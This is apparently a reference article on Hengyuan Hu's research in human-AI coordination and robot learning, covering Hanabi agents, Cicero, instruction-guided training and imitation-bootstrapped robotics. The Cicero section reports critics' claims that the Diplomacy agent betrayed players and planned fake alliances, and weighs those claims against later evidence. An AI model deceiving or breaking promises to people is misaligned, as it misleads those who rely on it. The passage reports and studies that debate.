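The top row also includes two newcomers, whose games account for most of piKL3's lead over the comparison agent. Hu and colleagues accept that the difference between the two agents is not significant. They conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts, but the evidence for this is also weak, because the gap of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the averages are treated as independent. Experts did much better with each other than with either agent, probably because they share well-known conventions and the training data contains few of their games, since they mostly play on other sites.

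The second experiment tested whether piKL3 was a better partner for experts than the comparison agent. Each expert played up to 20 games, switching agents after every game, and earned $0.60 per point. The experts knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 points over 111 games with the comparison agent, and had perfect scores in 31.9% and 22.5% of those games, respectively. The p-values were 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games, so the advantage is likely but not firmly established. The team couldn't run enough games to test the stages separately, so it's unclear which of them helped.

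Other-play and off-belief learning use no human data and aim to play well with unfamiliar partners in general. piKL3 is meant for people who play Hanabi online, and it learns their conventions from their games. Hu and colleagues left the data-free methods out of the tests because they thought the comparison unfair. Those methods score about 16 with an imitation model of human play, while piKL3 and the comparison agent, which trained for such partners, score about 23. Because the tests left out the data-free methods, they can't show how much the human data improves play with real people.

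The data is also the method's main limitation. Few tasks have 240,000 recorded examples of people cooperating, and generating the extra games took 500 graphics cards 42 hours. In 2025, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* still described a "pressing need" for methods that make good use of limited human data.

### Cicero

Hu is an author of *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, which Science published in December 2022. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. The paper's agent, Cicero, predicted what the other players would do using variants of piKL and a human policy that took the conversation into account. It then chose its own moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, against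 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. The paper lists Hu as one of 14 equal contributors and credits him with unspecified work on algorithms, code and experiments, but not with writing the text.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, disputed this and called Cicero "an expert liar". It said the agent had betrayed other players and planned a fake alliance in advance. In *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article in The Conversation, the same critics also challenged Meta's statement that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, team member Mike Lewis had implied in a tweet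 that the agent could not deliberately deceive.

The design explains some of the disagreement. Cicero wrote each message to match the moves it planned at that moment, but it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received another message. It could therefore make a promise that fitted its plan and break that promise later in the same turn. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledged that some messages contradicted the plans they were meant to match. A broken promise in a transcript therefore does not prove that Cicero intended to break it, although the player who relied on it was misled either way.

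Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but was poor at deception and persuasion, which suggests that it did not owe its success to lying. The human players lied more than Cicero did, and USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reported that they lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI.

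## Guiding agents with language and robots with demonstrations

Three years before Cicero, which used language to talk to other players, Hu worked on an agent that wrote down its own plans in natural language.

### Orders in a strategy game

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) splits an agent for a real-time strategy game into two models. Players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. The instructor model writes an order, such as "build 3 dragons", based on the state of the game. The executor model reads the five most recent orders and chooses an action for every unit. Hu and Denis Yarats were equal first authors.

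Both models learned by imitating people, who played 5,392 games in pairs against rule-based opponents. One person in each pair could only type orders, and the other had to carry them out without trying to win. The games produced about 76,000 orders, roughly 51,000 of them different, and each order led to about seven actions. Some orders, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", were hard to interpret without context.

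The baseline was a single model that copied the same players' actions without using orders. The table shows how agents with an instructor did against it for each way the executor processed the orders.

| Executor | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders (baseline against itself) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| Treats each order as one symbol | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Reads the words but ignores their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
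| Reads the words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

An executor that reads individual words can apply what it learned from one instruction to others that share some of those words. Word order gives a small further benefit, since attacking a dragon with an archer is not the same as attacking an archer with a dragon. A larger choice of instructions also helped. The best instructor picked from the 500 most common instructions, and its win rate fell to 47.8% when it had only 50.

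These results show that written plans improve imitation, but they don't show how well the agent would play against people. The executor sometimes acted without an order, and the instructor sometimes gave orders for units the team didn't have. Hu and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as the next step.

### Choosing a convention with an instruction

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) lets a person control which convention an agent learns by describing it in words. Unlike piKL3, this method doesn't need a large collection of human games.

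They first tried the idea in a small game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the others worth −1. Alice can see the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see them, and either takes a ball or quits. Each ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. Ordinary training produced codes that worked perfectly but were baffling. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs produced the obvious strategy, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats herself. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the language model couldn't determine when Bob should quit, so he learned that from the rewards.

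In Hanabi, experienced players often use colour hints for cards to play and number hints for cards to save, but the opposite convention works just as well. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. Under the colour version, the agent should play cards when its partner names their colour, and otherwise consider giving a colour hint. The number version swaps the roles of colour and number hints.

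Before training, a program describes in words each possible last move by the partner and each possible reply. It then asks GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, whether the agent should make that reply under the instruction. A "yes" scores 1 and a "no" scores 0, and the program converts the scores into probabilities p proportional to exp(score).

Training then uses the same rule as for piKL3, with p in place of the model of human players, so the agent favours the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log p(a). The program sets the probabilities so that log p is exactly 1 higher for an approved action than for any other, which makes approval worth λ points. Hu and Sadigh started λ at 0.15 and halved it after every fifth of the training, so by the end it was below 0.01. This small bonus can decide between two equally good conventions, but it won't make the agent give up points to follow the instruction.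 The language model doesn't need to be good at Hanabi, since its only information about the game is the partner's last move.

Both agents started from the first level of off-belief learning, which has no conventions, and ended up with different conventions. To get a partner to play a red 3, agents trained with the colour instruction tend to say "red", while those trained with the number instruction tend to say "three". Playing with copies of themselves, the colour agent averaged 23.78 points and the number agent 23.92, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained without an instruction. Both did about as well with agents from other training runs that had used the same instruction.

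Ten people then played one game with each of three partners: the agent trained without an instruction, one of the instructed agents without seeing its instruction, and the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The order was random, and a team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
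| Instructed, but the person doesn't see the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person reads the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The gap of 10.9 points between the instructed agents is about 2.8 times its standard error if the averages are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few players. But the instructed agents were no easier to play with until people read the instruction. The training's main benefit is a strategy simple enough to explain in a few lines. The test does not show whether a written summary of the other agent's habits would have helped as much, though that agent mixed colour and number hints and would be harder to describe.

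The method still works when the language model makes some mistakes. With a simpler instruction, GPT-3.5 answered about 3% of the questions incorrectly, but the resulting agents still scored about 23.7 when paired with agents trained on the original wording. Changing an agent's convention after training was much less successful. When Hu and Sadigh added the colour bonus to a finished agent, its score with a colour-hinting partner rose only from 21.86 to 22.04, so following a new instruction currently requires more training.

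The method also requires actions that people can describe in words. Hu and Sadigh pointed out that this rules out many robot tasks, where an action may be a set of joint angles for an arm. Hu has mostly used demonstrations instead in his robot research.

### Imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning

A robot that learns by trial and error often gets a reward only when it finishes the task. If it starts with random movements, it may never finish, so it has nothing to learn from. It can instead learn by copying demonstrations, but it may then fail in situations they don't cover. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) proposed IBRL, a method that combines the two approaches. The paper appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2024.

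IBRL first trains an imitation policy on the demonstrations and then leaves it unchanged. A separate policy learns by reinforcement learning. At each step both policies propose an action, and the robot carries out

the action with the higher Q(s, a), out of a_IL and a_RL

where a_IL comes from the imitation policy and a_RL from the learning policy. The program makes the same comparison when it updates its Q-values. Its training target for the action the robot has just taken is

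r + γ × the higher of Q(s′, a′_IL) and Q(s′, a′_RL)

where r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the two a′ terms are the actions that the policies propose there.

Suppose a robot is reaching for a block and γ is 0.99. The imitation policy proposes a movement with a Q-value of 0.40, and the learning policy proposes one with 0.25. The robot makes the imitation policy's movement and gets no reward because it hasn't lifted the block yet. In its new position, the two policies' proposals have Q-values of 0.50 and 0.30, respectively. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, so the program raises its estimate for the movement it made from 0.40 towards 0.495. With only the learning policy's next proposal, the target would have been 0.297, and the program would have lowered its estimate for a useful movement because the learning policy couldn't yet follow it up well.

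Q-values start out random, so a high one is unreliable at first. Hu and colleagues put the demonstrations into the program's memory of past experience before training starts, to give it some successes to learn from. They also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the learning policy's network during training so that the policy doesn't rely too heavily on early, noisy results.

Earlier methods often trained one policy on both the demonstrations and the rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the demonstrations. Deciding how strong to make the penalty and when to relax it takes many trial runs. IBRL has no such penalty, and it can use different networks for its imitation and reinforcement learning policies. In the experiments, a deep image network worked better for imitation and a shallower one for reinforcement learning.

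In theory, if the robot always chooses the action with the higher Q-value, it may never try the best action when that action's initial value is too low, and so never correct the estimate. Hu and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which chooses each proposal with probability proportional to exp(βQ). With β at 10, as in their experiments, the robot in the example would follow the imitation policy about 82% of the time and the learning policy 18%. The softer rule worked better when the program received exact positions, but always choosing the higher Q-value was enough when it received camera images.

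#### Results in simulation

Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with three other methods that use demonstrations. RLPD takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations. Regularised fine-tuning (RFT) first imitates the demonstrations, then adds reinforcement learning with a penalty like the one described above. MoDem learns a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to plan.

Four of the six simulated tasks came from Meta-World, a standard set of robot exercises, each with three scripted demonstrations. IBRL and RFT both solved all four within 40,000 steps. MoDem learned more slowly and took about ten hours of computing per run, compared with one hour for the others.

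The other two tasks came from Robomimic, a harder benchmark with human demonstrations. One was to put a can in the right bin, with 10 demonstrations, and the other was to fit a square nut over a peg, with 50. IBRL, RLPD and RFT all eventually learned the can task from camera images. Only IBRL solved the nut task within 500,000 steps, while RLPD and RFT stayed below 60% success.

When the program received exact positions, RLPD and RFT failed to learn either task. With dropout added, both could largely solve the tasks but needed more practice than IBRL, so dropout accounts for part of IBRL's lead. The imitation policy's proposals also contribute, since IBRL got worse without them during action and worse still without them in the training target.

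#### Results on real robots

The real-world tasks were lifting a foam block, opening a drawer and hanging a cloth on a hook. The team used 10 demonstrations for the block and 30 for each of the other two, and tested the final policies 20 times per task.

In the hardest version of the lifting test, the block started at the edge of the wrist camera's view. The imitation policy had not been trained on this starting position and failed every time, while IBRL succeeded 95% of the time. In the drawer task, IBRL scored 100% after 10,000 steps, while RLPD and RFT scored 15% or less. After 16,000 steps, IBRL scored 95%, and neither of the others had fully solved the task.

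Hanging the cloth was the hardest task because a small difference in where the robot grasps it can change how it falls. After about two hours of training, IBRL succeeded in 85% of trials and the better of the two other reinforcement learning methods in 35%. Imitation alone succeeded in 65%. IBRL's lead over imitation is four trials out of 20 and could easily be luck, but its lead over the other reinforcement learning methods is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

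A person had to reset the scene after every attempt, and Hu and colleagues say that large-scale use would require robots to do this themselves. They also built a separate success detector for each task. For the drawer, they used a side camera to detect a red patch visible only when the drawer was open. The team used fairly simple imitation policies and left stronger ones, such as those based on diffusion models, to future work.

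#### A 2026 challenger

IBRL evaluates both proposals with one Q-function that starts from random values. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) argue that this is IBRL's main weakness. Their method, Q2RL, first runs the imitation policy a few times to estimate how good its actions are. It then uses a frozen copy of these estimates to evaluate the imitation policy's proposals, and a second copy, which it keeps updating, to evaluate the other policy's.

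Q2RL beat IBRL in most tests. On a real robot, they inserted a peg equally well when IBRL had demonstrations in memory, but without them IBRL never succeeded. Even with demonstrations, IBRL failed every attempt at assembling pipes and collecting parts into a tray. Q2RL raised the imitation policy's success rate 3.75-fold on the pipe task and doubled it on the tray task. During peg training, IBRL twice pushed hard enough to make the robot shut down with a fault, which never happened with Q2RL.

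In the simulated comparison with camera images, Dodeja and colleagues gave every method the same standard image network instead of the one designed for IBRL. They suggest that this may be why IBRL failed on the can task, which it had solved in the original paper. Q2RL requires a measure of how likely the imitation policy is to choose each action, which diffusion policies don't normally provide. IBRL needs only the proposed action, so it can work with more kinds of imitation policy.

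### Separate modes for reaching and fine movements

A policy that chooses a new movement ten times a second may need hundreds of decisions to reach for a cup, and small errors add up. *What's the Move?* (Sundaresan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), on which Hu is joint first author, addresses this with SPHINX, a method that gives the robot two modes. In reaching mode, SPHINX finds a salient point in a 3D scan of the scene, such as the handle of a mug, and predicts where the gripper should go relative to it. A controller then moves the gripper there in a straight line. Close to the object, the robot switches to small movements guided by a camera on its wrist. SPHINX learned each task from 20 to 60 demonstrations and averaged 86.7% success across four real tasks, including making coffee, and two simulated ones. When the team moved the outside cameras, SPHINX still stacked cups in 9 of 10 trials, while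 a leading image-based method failed in all 10. A version that predicted gripper positions without salient points did worse than ordinary step-by-step policies on the harder of the tasks used for that comparison. Most of SPHINX's failures happened during fine movements.

*HOMER* (Sundaresan, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) extends SPHINX to a robot arm on a wheeled base. Hu is sixth of the ten authors, and the paper is listed for the ICRA robotics conference in 2026. The learned policy outputs only where the gripper should go and when to change modes. A separate controller calculates how the wheels and arm should move together to put it there, within the robot's joint limits and without its parts colliding with each other. With 20 demonstrations per task, HOMER succeeded in 79.17% of trials across three simulated and three real household tasks, such as opening cabinets and sweeping up rubbish,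 compared with about 50% for the next best method. HOMER can also take a target point from a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, and this helps it find unfamiliar objects in a cluttered room.

These methods need new demonstrations for each task, while some general-purpose models can now control a robot without any. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48% success on 42 simulated tasks, ahead of all 40 specialised robot policies on the public leaderboard. However, it received written task guidance that the other policies did not. It scored only 4% on the tasks that demand precision, where one of the specialised policies reached 20%, so training on robot data still has a clear advantage in fine manipulation.
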